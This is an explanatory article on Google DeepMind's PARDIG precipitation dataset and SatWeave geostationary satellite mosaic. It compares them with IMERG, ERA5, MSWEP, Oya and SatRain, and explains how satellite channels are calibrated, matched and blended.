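# PARDIG and SatWeave: Google DeepMind's Open Rainfall and Satellite Image Datasets

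## What did Google DeepMind release, and how is rain observed?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released PARDIG and SatWeave, two open datasets for weather and climate research, on 13 November 2026. PARDIG is a series of global maps of precipitation, which includes rain, snow and any other water or ice that falls from clouds. A neural network produces the maps from satellite images and estimated atmospheric conditions, and the current version has a map for every 15 minutes. SatWeave is a series of global satellite images. Each image combines views from several weather satellites, because a satellite in a fixed position over the equator can observe only part of the Earth.

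The announcement, Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026), comes from the WeatherNext team, which builds the laboratory's AI weather forecasting models. The team had already used both datasets to build WeatherNext 3, its latest global model. Seventeen researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research wrote the paper that accompanies the data. *PARDIG* (Shalev, Rasp and colleagues, 2026) explains how the dataset's neural network works and reports the researchers' own tests of it. The name is short for "Precipitation AI Reanalysis: Densely Inferred GPM". GPM is the Global Precipitation Measurement mission, whose main satellite carries the radar that the network learned from. A reanalysis is usually a reconstruction of past weather that a physical model of the atmosphere makes from old observations. In PARDIG, a neural network does the last step, estimating rain from satellite images and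 data on the atmosphere.

PARDIG comes in two versions. PARDIG-NRT (for "near real time") covers 2016 to the present, and each new map appears roughly two to eight hours after the moment it shows. PARDIG-LR (for "long record") covers 1999 to 2023 and uses coarser inputs, because the better satellite images do not go back that far.

| Dataset | Content | Period | Grid spacing | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
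| PARDIG-NRT | Precipitation rate | 2016 to present | 0.1° | 15 minutes |
| PARDIG-LR | Precipitation rate | 1999 to 2023 | 0.1° | 1 hour or finer |
| SatWeave | Satellite images in 17 channels | 2016 to present | 0.1° | 30 minutes through 2025, 1 hour from 2026 |

A channel is one band of wavelengths that a satellite instrument records. A global grid with 0.1° spacing has about 6.5 million points, which are about 11 km apart at the equator. Google DeepMind's product page, *WeatherNext 3*, describes SatWeave as a mosaic of images from five satellites, updated every 60 minutes. That interval applies to new images, while the archive up to the end of 2025 has one every 30 minutes.

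Only PARDIG is "multi-decade", although the summary of Google DeepMind's announcement uses the term for both datasets. PARDIG's two versions together cover 1999 to the present, but Shalev and colleagues advise caution with the years before 2008. SatWeave starts in 2016 and covers less than eleven years, so researchers who need satellite images from the 1990s or 2000s will need another source.

### Who needs rainfall maps

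Flood forecasters feed rainfall data into models of how water runs off the land and into rivers, so errors in the rainfall data cause errors in the river forecasts. Shalev and colleagues list gaps in rainfall observations among the main limits on these models' accuracy. Hydrologists need long rainfall records to set up their models, and people who plan farming or prepare for disasters need them too. Weather forecasters need to know where rain fell to check their forecasts, and developers of AI forecasting models need the same data for training.

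The timing of rain matters as much as the amount. Sixty millimetres spread evenly over a day is 2.5 mm an hour, which most rivers can carry off, but the same amount in one hour can cause a flash flood. A daily total does not distinguish the two. Rain also varies over shorter distances than temperature or air pressure, so a thunderstorm can soak one valley and leave the next one dry. A useful rainfall map therefore needs fine detail in both space and time, and it has to cover places without instruments.

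### Rain gauges

A rain gauge catches precipitation in a container and measures the depth of the water that collects. This measurement is direct, and meteorologists use gauges as the reference for most other methods. But a gauge's opening is only about as wide as a dinner plate. When researchers compare a gauge with a satellite estimate for a patch several kilometres across, some of the disagreement comes from the difference in area, not from an error in either. Many gauges record only daily totals, and some transmit only when it rains, so their data leave out the dry hours. In wind, snowflakes blow past the opening and the gauge catches too little. There are almost no gauges over the open ocean.

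Only 13.4% of the world's land has enough rain gauges to meet the minimum density that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, set in 1992 for monitoring annual precipitation. That minimum is one gauge per 10,000 square kilometres in polar and arid regions, and higher in mountains, small islands and cities. The 13.4% figure comes from *Precipitation observing network gaps limit climate change impact assessment*, a *Nature* study by Su, Miao and colleagues (2026) that used the records of 221,483 gauges from 1900 to 2022. When the researchers counted only stations with more than 30 years of records and less than 10% of the data missing, the share fell to 1.9%.

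The gauges are also concentrated in some countries. Europe has 2.4 gauges per 1,000 square kilometres and Germany alone has 22.4, while Africa has 0.09, or about one gauge for an area the size of Jamaica. Su and colleagues found 119,731 stations operating in 2022, more than half of them in Asia, where China has installed many automatic gauges. The count has been falling on most continents other than Asia and North America. Su and colleagues attribute the loss of long records since the 1980s mainly to poor data sharing, the end of the Soviet Union and economic conflicts. They also find too few gauges on high ground everywhere, citing the Tibetan Plateau as an example, although mountains strongly affect rainfall and feed many of the large rivers.

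The 13.4% figure could understate or overstate today's coverage. The study covers only gauges whose data countries exchange internationally, so it misses those whose owners don't share their readings. The authors point out that opening such data could be a cheap way to fill gaps in parts of Europe and Asia. But more than a third of the gauges in the collection had not been active within the past 30 years, so working gauges may well cover a smaller share of land. The standard is also modest because it applies to annual totals, and a region can meet it with far too few gauges to catch an afternoon thunderstorm.

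Su and colleagues think gauges are still needed to check satellite measurements. They write that Africa has too few gauges for researchers to evaluate the accuracy of satellite rainfall products there. The lack of gauges also limits what anyone can establish about PARDIG, because a global map is hardest to test in the places without gauges, where it is most useful.

### Ground radar

A weather radar sends out pulses of microwaves and records the echoes from raindrops, hail and snow. The delay of an echo gives the distance, and its strength, which meteorologists call reflectivity, indicates how much is falling. By sweeping in a circle every few minutes, one radar can track the showers within a hundred kilometres or more, in greater detail than any network of gauges.

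Converting the radar echo to an amount of rain introduces errors. For drops much smaller than the wavelength, the strength of the echo rises with the sixth power of the drop's diameter, while the amount of water rises only with the third. A 4 mm drop therefore returns as strong an echo as 4,096 drops of 1 mm, but holds only as much water as 64 of them. Two showers with the same echo can bring different amounts of rain, depending on the size of their drops. Because the Earth curves, the beam also gets higher above the ground with distance, so far from the radar it passes over the lowest layers of the cloud. Mountains can block it entirely.

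Weather services correct for part of this by adjusting the radar readings to nearby gauges. The American system MRMS (Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor) merges about 180 radars with gauge data, and Japan's weather agency combines its radars with a national gauge network. These composites are probably the best continuous picture of rain for those countries, which is why Shalev and colleagues use such composites to test PARDIG. But radars are expensive to build and maintain, so dense networks exist only in a handful of developed regions, and they cover only a coastal strip of the oceans.

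### Imagers in geostationary orbit

A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km above the equator in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it stays above one point. Its camera photographs the same third or so of the globe every 10 or 15 minutes, day and night, which lets it follow a storm's growth more closely than any other instrument in space.

These cameras, or imagers, record reflected sunlight and the infrared radiation that the Earth and its clouds give off. The US weather agency NOAA publishes the *Global Mosaic of Geostationary Satellite Imagery*, which shows the basic set of channels. A visible channel near 0.6 micrometres shows clouds in daylight. One near 6.7 micrometres responds to water vapour, and one near 12 micrometres measures heat radiation and hence the temperature of the ground or the cloud top. A fourth channel is near 3.8 micrometres. The mosaic combines images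 from five satellites at a resolution of about 3 km. It stops at 60° north and south because the satellites view areas nearer the poles at too low an angle.

None of these channels measures rain. The imager usually records only the top of a cloud, which is an indirect sign of rain. Tall clouds have cold tops and often rain hard, but temperature is an imperfect guide. High, thin ice clouds are cold and produce no rain, and a low, warm cloud over a coastal range can rain for hours while looking unremarkable from above. The texture of the cloud top, its changes from one image to the next, and the differences between channels provide further clues. A neural network can learn to use these patterns, but it must be trained on measurements of the rain itself.

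### Passive microwave sensors

Everything on Earth gives off faint microwaves. Clouds let much of this radiation through, but raindrops and larger pieces of ice do not, so a passive microwave sensor, which receives radiation but sends out no signal, can detect what lies inside a cloud. This works well over the sea, where rain appears as a bright patch because raindrops give off more microwave radiation than the water surface. Over land, the ground is also bright and hides the drops, so the estimate depends mostly on ice higher in the cloud, which scatters the radiation from below and leaves a dark patch. Rain from shallow clouds with little ice is easily missed, and snow on the ground can look like falling snow.

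Microwave sensors have to fly low because microwaves are hundreds of times longer than the infrared waves an imager uses, and longer waves need a larger antenna to give a sharp picture from the same distance. From geostationary orbit, that would take a dish many metres across. The sensors therefore travel on satellites a few hundred kilometres up, including American and European polar-orbiting weather satellites. These circle the Earth in about an hour and a half and pass over a given town for only a moment, leaving gaps between measurements. NASA's rainfall product IMERG fills these gaps by shifting the measured rain along and interpolating, which can blur the finer structure.

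### The radar on the GPM Core Observatory

The remaining method is to put a radar in orbit. The GPM Core Observatory, a satellite that the United States and Japan launched in 2014, carries the Dual-frequency Precipitation Radar. Like a radar on the ground, it sends out pulses and times the echoes, but it does so from above the rain. The delay gives the height of whatever reflected the pulse, so the radar can separate the layer just above the ground from the ice several kilometres higher up. An imager cannot do this, and a passive sensor can do it only roughly. The second frequency helps with the problem of drop size, because large and small drops affect the two signals differently and comparing them narrows down what kind of rain produced the echo. One instrument also makes all the measurements, over both land and sea, whereas ground networks differ between countries in equipment and calibration.

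The satellite also carries a passive sensor, the GPM Microwave Imager. The Combined Radar-Radiometer Algorithm (CORRA) merges the readings of both instruments into profiles of precipitation from the cloud down toward the ground. Shalev and colleagues use the rate nearest the surface, in millimetres per hour, as the quantity that PARDIG learns to predict. CORRA produces a list of footprints rather than a map. Each footprint is one radar measurement of a patch of ground about 5 km across, with a latitude, a longitude, a time and a single rate. The rates are estimates, since the algorithm calculates them from echoes and radiation, and the radar detects drizzle and light snow poorly because their echoes are faint.

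An active radar is precise but covers less ground, because it has to light up each footprint with its own pulses and wait for the echo. The satellite moves over the ground at about 7 km a second, so the radar has roughly 0.7 seconds to scan each row before the next is due. In that time it scans about 49 footprints, each 5 km across, which make a strip about 245 km wide. In an hour it collects some 250,000 footprints. If each stands for a square of 5 km by 5 km, they cover about 6 million square kilometres, a little more than 1% of the Earth's surface.

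The radar passes over a given place only once every few days, and most thunderstorms form and die without being measured. Because the satellite's orbit is tilted at 65° to the equator, the radar's strips reach only to about 67° north and south, so it takes no measurements over northern Scandinavia, much of Greenland and nearly all of Antarctica. Even between those latitudes, almost all of a complete rain map for a particular hour has to be worked out from other sources.

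## How do other global rainfall datasets work?

Several groups publish global rainfall maps, and they fill the gaps between measurements in different ways. NASA estimates how rain moves between satellite passes. The European weather centre ECMWF calculates rainfall with a physical model. A group led from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia blends other groups' estimates and corrects them with rain gauges. Google's earlier dataset, Oya, infers rain from geostationary satellite images. Each method has its own kind of error, and PARDIG's design is partly a response to those errors.

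### IMERG

IMERG, NASA's Integrated Multi-satellitE Retrievals for GPM, starts with readings from passive microwave sensors in low orbit. A program called GPROF turns each sensor's readings into rainfall rates. Because the sensors differ, NASA adjusts the rates to match those of CORRA, the combined radar and microwave product that PARDIG also learned from. This yields strips of rainfall data on a common scale, each showing the rain when a satellite passed. The wait for the next pass can exceed three hours in the tropics, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Satellite-Based Estimation and Detection of Rain* (Pfreundschuh, Arulraj and colleagues, 2025).

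IMERG fills the gaps between satellite passes by "morphing". It takes the rain pattern from the last pass and moves it along with the weather in half-hour steps. Once the next pass is available, it also moves that later pattern backward in time and combines the two, giving more weight to the one nearer in time. If one satellite measures a shower at 10 mm an hour at 14:00 and another measures it at 2 mm an hour at 17:00, simple weighting by time gives an estimate of about 7 mm an hour for 15:00. If the shower peaked at 30 mm an hour at 15:30, the estimate misses the peak because neither satellite recorded it.

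A storm that forms and dies between two passes leaves no pattern to move, so IMERG also uses infrared images from geostationary satellites, starting about 90 minutes from the nearest pass. These images mostly show cloud tops, so the estimates get worse as the time from a pass increases. When the forward and backward patterns don't line up, averaging them also turns two small areas of heavy rain into one larger area of moderate rain. IMERG includes a step that restores the local mix of light and heavy rates, but it can't recover a peak that the sensors never measured.

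NASA issues IMERG in three versions. Early appears about four hours after the observation and can only move rain forward in time from the last satellite pass, because the next pass has not happened yet or its data have not arrived. Late appears after 12 to 14 hours and also moves rain backward from the next pass. Final takes about three and a half months because it needs a monthly analysis of rain gauges from the Global Precipitation Climatology Centre (GPCC) in Germany. In a simplified example, if the gauges in an area collected 120 mm in a month and IMERG estimated 100 mm, the adjustment raises every estimate for that month by a fifth. This improves the monthly total but does not correct the date of a storm assigned to the wrong day.

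The current version of IMERG is V07, and NASA has not yet finished its replacement, V08. According to NASA's *IMERG V08 Transition Schedule* (2026), the V07 Final record stops in September 2025 because the agency is upgrading GPROF and CORRA, and the new inputs could cause a break in the old record. In April, NASA planned to release V08 Final in the summer. Its *Update to the IMERG V08 Transition Schedule, Aug. 2026* (2026) moved that release to the autumn and put the switch of Early and Late in the winter at the soonest. Shalev and colleagues still listed V07 as the latest version in November. Until V08 arrives, researchers have no Final data after September 2025, so the usual delay of three and a half months does not apply.

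Early and Late continue in what NASA calls a "hybrid" mode, using the V07 program and the new GPROF. Since March 2026, NASA has calibrated them with seasonal values from previous years instead of current CORRA data, and it warns that the record may contain jumps. These could affect comparisons between this year's Early rainfall and last year's.

V08 could also be noticeably better. NASA announced in *PMM PPS GES DISC Release GPM Data Processed Under Algorithm 08* (2026) that GPROF now uses a neural network instead of its older statistical method. Huffman, Kummerow and colleagues write in *Status and Development of Version 08 in the NASA GPM Activities* (2026) that IMERG itself will handle microwave sensors of differing quality more flexibly. The published comparisons between PARDIG and IMERG all use V07, so they may not hold for V08.

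### ERA5 and HRES

ECMWF produces ERA5 and HRES with the same kind of model. ERA5 is a reanalysis with hourly data from 1940, and HRES is ECMWF's operational high-resolution forecast. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. At regular intervals, ECMWF compares the model's atmosphere with observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and weather stations, and adjusts it to match them more closely. It uses almost no rain measurements in this step. The model calculates rain from the adjusted temperature, wind and humidity, so ERA5's rainfall is a short forecast, while the rest of the dataset stays close to observations.

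ERA5's boxes are 0.25° wide, or about 28 km at the equator, while the rising air in a thunderstorm may be only a few kilometres across. The model can't simulate clouds that small, so it uses formulas, called parameterizations, to estimate how much rain they would produce given the box's average temperature and humidity. If a storm drops 50 mm an hour on a patch 8 km by 8 km and the rest of the box stays dry, the average for the box is about 4 mm an hour. That average may be correct, but a flood forecaster couldn't tell from it that there was a cloudburst.

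The formulas add further errors. Shalev and colleagues name three that earlier studies had documented well: models produce light rain too often, make heavy rain too weak, and start the day's thunderstorms too early. The timing error occurs because the formulas respond too quickly to heating. As the sun warms the ground on a summer day, the air becomes unstable, and a formula can start to produce rain almost at once. Real clouds take hours to grow deep enough, so rain over land is often heaviest in the late afternoon or evening.

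HRES has a finer grid than ERA5, at 0.1°, and ECMWF has improved the physics in HRES since it fixed the design of ERA5. A new forecast starts every six hours, and joining the first six hours of each one gives a continuous estimate of current rain. But to publish on time, ECMWF has to stop collecting observations earlier than it does for ERA5, which releases preliminary data after about five days and checked data after two to three months.

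Models do better with the wide bands of rain along weather fronts, which stretch over many boxes. Wang, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MSWEP V3* that satellite products do better with thunderstorms. Their dataset combines models and satellite products.

### MSWEP V3

MSWEP (Multi-Source Weighted-Ensemble Precipitation) provides hourly maps from 1979 onward on a 0.1° grid. Wang and colleagues make version 3 in two stages. In the first, machine-learning models combine rainfall estimates from IMERG, ERA5 and other products with air temperature and fixed information such as terrain, climate and location. The models are sets of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of thresholds and assign an estimate to each group. The researchers trained them on data from 15,959 gauges and on radar data that other groups had adjusted using gauges.

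Four models work in sequence. One estimates the day's total rainfall, and another estimates the amount in each three-hour period. A third corrects the range of the estimates, because a model that minimises its average error tends to underestimate heavy rain. The last divides the three-hour amounts into hourly ones. Some inputs are missing for some years and places, so the team trained 18 such sequences and statistically matched their outputs to limit jumps where one sequence replaces another.

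To test the result, the researchers used 15,958 gauges that they had left out of training. Their main score is the Kling-Gupta Efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²]

Here r is the correlation between estimated and measured rain, β is the ratio of their averages and γ compares how much they vary. A perfect estimate has a KGE of 1. For daily rain, the main MSWEP sequence had a median KGE of 0.69 before any gauge correction, compared with 0.62 for IMERG Final, 0.61 for ERA5 and 0.46 for IMERG Late. Wang and colleagues think monthly gauge correction is of limited use for daily data, yet IMERG Final, which has it, scored clearly higher than IMERG Late, which does not.

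ERA5's good result partly reflects where the gauges are. Most stand in the middle latitudes, where fronts bring much of the rain and where ECMWF also has plenty of observations to correct its model. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well ERA5 estimates rain from thunderstorms in central Africa. MSWEP's lead has the same limitation, because the team split the gauges at random, which left many test gauges in the same well-measured regions as the training gauges.

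MSWEP's first estimate for a given hour is available after two hours, but it relies on PDIR-Now, a product that infers rain from infrared images, and that sequence scored only 0.33. Better sequences replace it after three or four hours, when IMERG and other inputs arrive, and the main one takes over after about five days, when ERA5 arrives. Flood forecasters who download the newest map therefore get a much weaker product than the one with the published score of 0.69.

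In the second stage, Wang and colleagues correct the maps with daily data from 57,666 gauges and the GPCC's monthly data, which come from about 86,000 gauges. For each grid point, the daily correction uses up to four gauges within 500 km. Closer gauges get more weight, but two gauges next to each other each get less because they provide much the same information. The weights also depend on how far rain usually extends in that region. A gauge is a better guide to rainfall around it in western Europe, where rain often covers large areas, than in a mountain range with isolated storms.

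The correction must also allow for the hour at which each gauge's day ends. Many observers empty their gauges in the morning, so Tuesday's total may be mostly Monday's rain. Wang and colleagues worked out each gauge's hour by shifting the hourly estimates until they best matched its record. Allowing for these hours raised the average correlation between IMERG Late and the gauges from 0.41 to 0.52, with no change to IMERG's data. They found that most studies neither report nor correct for reporting times, which casts some doubt on many published daily comparisons.

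To measure how much the daily correction helps, the researchers removed one gauge at a time and estimated its rain from its neighbours. The median correlation was 0.67 before correction, and the median gain was 0.09. Where another gauge was less than 10 km away, the gain was 0.22 in the tropics and 0.10 in cold climates. Half of the gauges in this test had a neighbour within 14 km, but half of the world's land outside Antarctica is more than 78.7 km from the nearest gauge in the collection, so the typical gain over land must be smaller than 0.09. Over the open ocean, the gain is close to zero.

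Shalev and colleagues note that gauge correction also delays the data and makes independent testing harder. They compared MSWEP with PARDIG using EURADCLIM, a European radar dataset. MSWEP's models had already been trained partly on that dataset, so the comparison if anything favours MSWEP. Gauges also introduce errors, since wind can make them miss up to 90% of precipitation. Over the oceans and near the poles, the models have to apply relationships learned on land, which Wang and colleagues warn can create false patterns.

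Blending also carries over errors from its inputs. Satellite products such as IMERG show rain starting 26 minutes too early on average and ending 7 minutes too early, so a shower appears to last 19 minutes too long. MSWEP inherits these errors. Ice high in a cloud affects a microwave sensor before the rain reaches the ground, and the slanted view of some satellites makes tall clouds appear out of place. When several products show the same storm at slightly different times, a blend tends to spread the storm across all of those times.

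### Oya

In *Oya*, Brempong, Hassen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to estimate CORRA's rainfall rates, using only geostationary satellite images as input rather than finished rainfall products. They focused mainly on the Global South, where radars and gauges are rare. Most of the team was at Google Research Africa, and George Huffman, who works on IMERG at NASA, was a co-author.

Older methods of this kind often use a single infrared channel and treat each pixel separately. Oya uses all the visible and infrared channels of each satellite, and its networks process patches of 128 by 128 pixels, each covering 640 km by 640 km. The GPM radar covers only a strip of each patch, so pixels outside that strip do not count toward the training error.

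Dry pixels outnumber wet ones by 18 to 1 in Oya's training data. A single network could do well by predicting no rain nearly everywhere, so Brempong and colleagues trained two. One predicts whether it is raining, and the other, trained only on rainy pixels, estimates how much. Oya multiplies their outputs. The second network predicts the logarithm of the rate, because light rain is far more common than heavy rain and the logarithm reduces the imbalance. Its training also gives extra weight to rare, heavy rates.

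CORRA had too little data to train the networks from scratch without overfitting, where a network fits its training examples too closely and performs poorly on new ones. The team therefore trained them first on IMERG Final, which covers every pixel, and then on CORRA. They tested the networks on CORRA data from 2022, which they had kept out of training. The scores below use the Critical Success Index (CSI), which is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and correctly predicted dry pixels do not count. The threshold for rain was 0.2 mm an hour.

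| Region | Oya | IMERG Early | IMERG Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.521 | 0.447 | 0.414 |
| Meteosat at 0° (Africa, Europe and the Atlantic) | 0.454 | 0.379 | 0.363 |
| Himawari (East Asia and Oceania) | 0.494 | 0.399 | 0.372 |
| Meteosat at 45° E (around the Indian Ocean) | 0.424 | 0.382 | 0.365 |
| GOES-16 (the Americas) | 0.467 | 0.370 | 0.349 |

Oya's advantage comes from fewer false alarms. Over Africa, 33% of the pixels where Oya estimated rain were dry according to CORRA, compared with 52% for IMERG Final. IMERG Final detected slightly more of the actual rain and had a higher CSI for heavy rain there. Oya did worst at high latitudes, where satellites view the clouds at a low angle, and in dry, high-altitude places such as the Tibetan Plateau.

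The test has biases in both directions. It favours Oya because Oya was trained on CORRA and because the test compares 5 km pixels, which are finer than IMERG's grid. It also favours IMERG, because CORRA data exist only where the GPM satellite is overhead, and at those moments IMERG has fresh microwave readings from the same satellite. The test therefore leaves out the hours between passes, when IMERG depends on morphing and is weakest.

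Brempong and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. For light rain over Africa, a network reached a CSI of 0.319 with one infrared channel and 0.490 with all the channels. Starting from IMERG Final raised that to 0.521. Larger patches helped up to 320 km across, but doubling the width again brought no consistent gain.

PARDIG keeps Oya's central idea of learning CORRA's rates from satellite images, but changes most of the rest. It adds atmospheric wind, temperature and humidity, which Oya does not use. It covers the whole globe with a single network, whereas Oya has separate models for the satellites and averages their estimates where the views overlap. PARDIG also learns only from GPM data, so it uses no gauge information, even indirectly through IMERG Final. Oya's experiment with patch sizes suggests that images from thousands of kilometres away add little to a local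 rain estimate. If so, PARDIG's global network probably benefits more from the atmospheric data and the lack of seams between patches than from distant images. Oya can run as soon as the images arrive, while PARDIG has to wait for the atmospheric data from HRES.

### SatRain

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. In the Oya test, IMERG Final scored 0.414 over Africa and 0.349 over the Americas, in the same year and by the same measure. If one team had published only the African score and another only the American one, readers could easily have mistaken a difference in weather for a difference in method. Pfreundschuh and colleagues describe this as a general problem with machine-learned rainfall estimates. Researchers develop methods for particular sensors, regions, periods and resolutions, and a method may also do better because it had more or cleaner training data.

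The International Precipitation Working Group, a body of specialists from satellite agencies and universities, set up a project to solve this, which produced SatRain, a shared set of training and test data. Each case begins with a pass of one of two microwave sensors. The GPM Microwave Imager has the finer resolution, with footprints of about 7 km by 4 km at 89 GHz, while the weather sounder ATMS has footprints 32 km wide at a similar frequency. For the same time and place, SatRain includes geostationary images, atmospheric data from ERA5 and a reference map of the rain, all on a grid with a spacing of about 4 km.

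SatRain's training data cover only the contiguous United States, where gauge-corrected radar from the MRMS network provides the reference. The tests use American data from 2022, radar data from South Korea and a very dense group of gauges in south-eastern Austria. Everyone who uses SatRain runs the same three tests, which are estimating the rain rate, detecting rain above 0.1 mm an hour and detecting heavy rain above 10 mm an hour.

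In the first trials, a neural network was more accurate than GPROF V7 in all three countries when both used the GPM imager's readings. This supports NASA's decision to put a neural network into GPROF V08. Networks that used only geostationary images were less accurate than the microwave network but did better than ERA5 overall. Image-based neural networks also beat decision-tree methods like those MSWEP uses, although the decision trees in these trials used raw microwave readings rather than finished rainfall products.

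The networks had marked biases in Korea and Austria, probably because they were trained only on American weather. Any method trained on ground radar runs this risk, which is a reason to train on GPM, whose radar measures rain over every inhabited continent. SatRain is less reliable for snow, because MRMS does not correct its snowfall estimates with gauges. Shalev and colleagues evaluated PARDIG with their own tests instead of SatRain's, so PARDIG and Oya still have no scores on this common benchmark.

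### Coverage, delay and use of gauges

The table leaves out SatRain because it is a set of test cases rather than a continuous map. The last column covers only direct gauge correction. MSWEP's models were also trained on gauge data, and Oya's networks were first trained on gauge-adjusted IMERG data.

| Dataset | Coverage | Resolution | Usual delay | Record | Gauge correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
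| PARDIG-NRT | Global | 0.1°, 15 minutes | 2–8 hours | 2016 to present | None |
| PARDIG-LR | Global | 0.1°, 1 hour or finer | Archive only | 1999–2023 | None |
| IMERG Early V07 | Complete from 60°N to 60°S | 0.1°, 30 minutes | About 4 hours | 1998 to present | None |
| IMERG Final V07 | Complete from 60°N to 60°S | 0.1°, 30 minutes | About 3.5 months, now on hold | 1998 to September 2025 | Monthly, over land |
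| ERA5 | Global | 0.25°, 1 hour | About 5 days | 1940 to present | None |
| HRES | Global | 0.1°, 1 hour | Hours | 2016 to present, as used for PARDIG | None |
| MSWEP V3 | Global | 0.1°, 1 hour | About 2 hours for the first, uncorrected estimate | 1979 to present | Daily and monthly, in the historical archive |
| Oya | 60°N to 60°S | About 5 km | Near real time | 2004 to present | None |

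## How does SatWeave join several satellites into one picture?

PARDIG's global network needs satellite images with the same channels and units everywhere, and SatWeave provides them. It combines images from the American GOES, European Meteosat and Japanese Himawari satellites. Their cameras differ in sharpness, timing and channels, so Google has to convert the images to a common form before joining them.

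### What the channels show

A visible channel at 0.64 micrometres (µm), in red light, records the sunlight that clouds reflect. Thick clouds look bright, but thin ice clouds look faint because they let much of the light through. The channel also shows the texture of cloud tops. A growing thunderstorm often has a lumpy top that casts shadows, while a layer of harmless grey cloud is usually smooth.

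Near-infrared channels also record reflected sunlight, at wavelengths just beyond what the eye can see. Plants reflect strongly at 0.86 µm, which helps distinguish land from water and thin cloud. At 1.61 µm, ice absorbs much more light than liquid water, so ice clouds look dark and droplet clouds look bright, though both are white to the eye. NOAA's *GOES-East*, a website with live images from the American satellite, labels the corresponding bands "Veggie" and "snow/ice".

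The 3.83 µm channel records both reflected sunlight and heat radiation by day, but only heat radiation at night. At night, fog and low cloud look colder in this channel than at 11.20 µm, while clear ground nearby looks about the same in both. Forecasters can therefore find low cloud that is almost the same temperature as the ground.

Water vapour absorbs most of the radiation emitted near the ground at 6.20 and 7.33 µm. The radiation that reaches the satellite comes from higher up, mainly from the upper troposphere at 6.20 µm and from a few kilometres lower at 7.33 µm. These channels show moist and dry air even where there are no clouds.

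In the thermal channel at 11.20 µm, the clear atmosphere absorbs little, so the reading is close to the temperature of the surface or cloud top below. Air cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so if the ground is at 25 °C and the cloud top is at −55 °C, the cloud top is about 12 km above the ground.

Comparing two thermal channels can help separate thunderstorms from cold but rainless ice clouds. Thin ice cloud absorbs slightly more at 12.40 µm than at 11.20 µm, so it usually looks colder at the longer wavelength, while a thick storm cloud looks nearly the same at both. Other thermal channels add information about whether a cloud is made of ice or water (8.59 µm), ozone (9.62 µm) and cloud height (13.30 µm).

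### How Google makes the mosaic

Shalev and colleagues describe SatWeave only briefly, as a merger of calibrated images from operational GOES, Meteosat and Himawari satellites. They say Global MetNet, an earlier Google model that forecasts rain up to 12 hours ahead, also used it. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025), which presents Global MetNet, describes the method more fully. The details below about units, software, channel matching and blending all come from that paper, so they may not match the public SatWeave exactly.

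Global MetNet's mosaic used seven satellites, including South Korea's GK-2A, and had a grid spacing of 0.05°. Google DeepMind lists five satellites for SatWeave, which has a spacing of 0.1°. But SatWeave probably matches channels in the same way, because the central wavelengths of the 11 channels that PARDIG uses are all within 0.01 µm of Global MetNet's.

**Calibration.** The process starts with level 1b data, which the satellite operators have already calibrated. A detector's raw output depends on its sensitivity, which changes as the instrument ages. Calibration converts this output into a physical quantity. For visible and near-infrared channels, the quantity is reflectance, the share of incoming sunlight that the scene reflects. For infrared channels, it is brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the measured radiation. A reading of 220 K (−53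 °C) should then mean the same thing whichever satellite made it.

**Reprojection.** Each satellite photographs the Earth as a disc. A pixel near the edge of the disc covers a much larger, more stretched patch of ground than one in the middle. Agrawal and colleagues use satpy, an open-source Python library for satellite data, to move each image onto a common map. For every point on the map, satpy finds the matching location in the disc and takes the value from there. The team combines each channel at the resolution of its sharpest input, but no finer than 1 km, to limit processing time.

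The images must also match in time. GOES and Himawari take a full image every 10 minutes and the older Meteosats every 15. Their schedules coincide every 30 minutes, so Global MetNet's mosaics are half an hour apart.

**Channel matching.** No two satellite series have quite the same channels. Agrawal and colleagues sort the channels of all the satellites from narrowest to widest, then go down the list and keep each one that doesn't overlap with a channel they have already kept. Each channel they keep defines one mosaic. They then assign each satellite's channels to the mosaics with the nearest central wavelengths, provided that the ranges overlap.

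SatWeave starts with the narrowest channels to preserve detail. The newer satellites have separate water-vapour channels at 6.20 and 6.94 µm, which define two mosaics. The older Meteosats have one wide channel, from about 5.4 to 7.2 µm, which joins the 6.20 µm mosaic. Starting with the wide channel would have prevented the two narrow ones from defining separate mosaics.

The procedure produced 18 mosaics:

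| Type | Wavelengths that the older Meteosats supply (µm) | Wavelengths from newer cameras only (µm) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.64 | 0.47, 0.51 |
| Near-infrared | 0.86, 1.61 | 0.91, 1.37, 2.25 |
| Shortwave infrared | 3.83 | None |
| Water vapour | 6.20, 7.33 | 6.94 |
| Thermal infrared | 8.59, 9.62, 11.20, 12.40, 13.30 | 10.40 |

PARDIG uses exactly the channels in the middle column. Shalev and colleagues don't explain this choice, but coverage is a likely reason. For most of the years since 2016, only the older Meteosats viewed Europe, Africa and the western Indian Ocean from above, so the other seven channels would have had a large gap there.

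The public version of SatWeave has 17 channels, one fewer than the 18 mosaics. Agrawal and colleagues describe 18 satellite channels but also list only 17 among Global MetNet's inputs. The missing channel may be 0.91 µm, because only Meteosat-12 records it.

**Blending.** Where the views of two or more satellites overlap, Agrawal and colleagues average them and give more weight to a satellite whose centre of view is closer. They use a Gaussian weight, which falls along a bell curve. In its standard form, the calculation is:

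T = Σ wᵢTᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here Tᵢ is the value from satellite i, dᵢ is the distance from the centre of that satellite's view, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The paper gives no value for σ, so anyone who rebuilds the mosaic has to choose one.

Suppose σ is 20° and two American satellites record the same cloud over the equator at 100° west. GOES-East is at 75° west and GOES-West at 137.2° west, according to the *NOAA Global Mosaic of Geostationary Satellite Imagery (GMGSI)* page in Amazon's catalogue of open data. The cloud is 25° from the centre of GOES-East's view and 37.2° from the centre of GOES-West's, so GOES-East gets 72% of the weight and GOES-West 28%. If GOES-East measures 220 K and GOES-West 224 K, the mosaic shows about 221 K.

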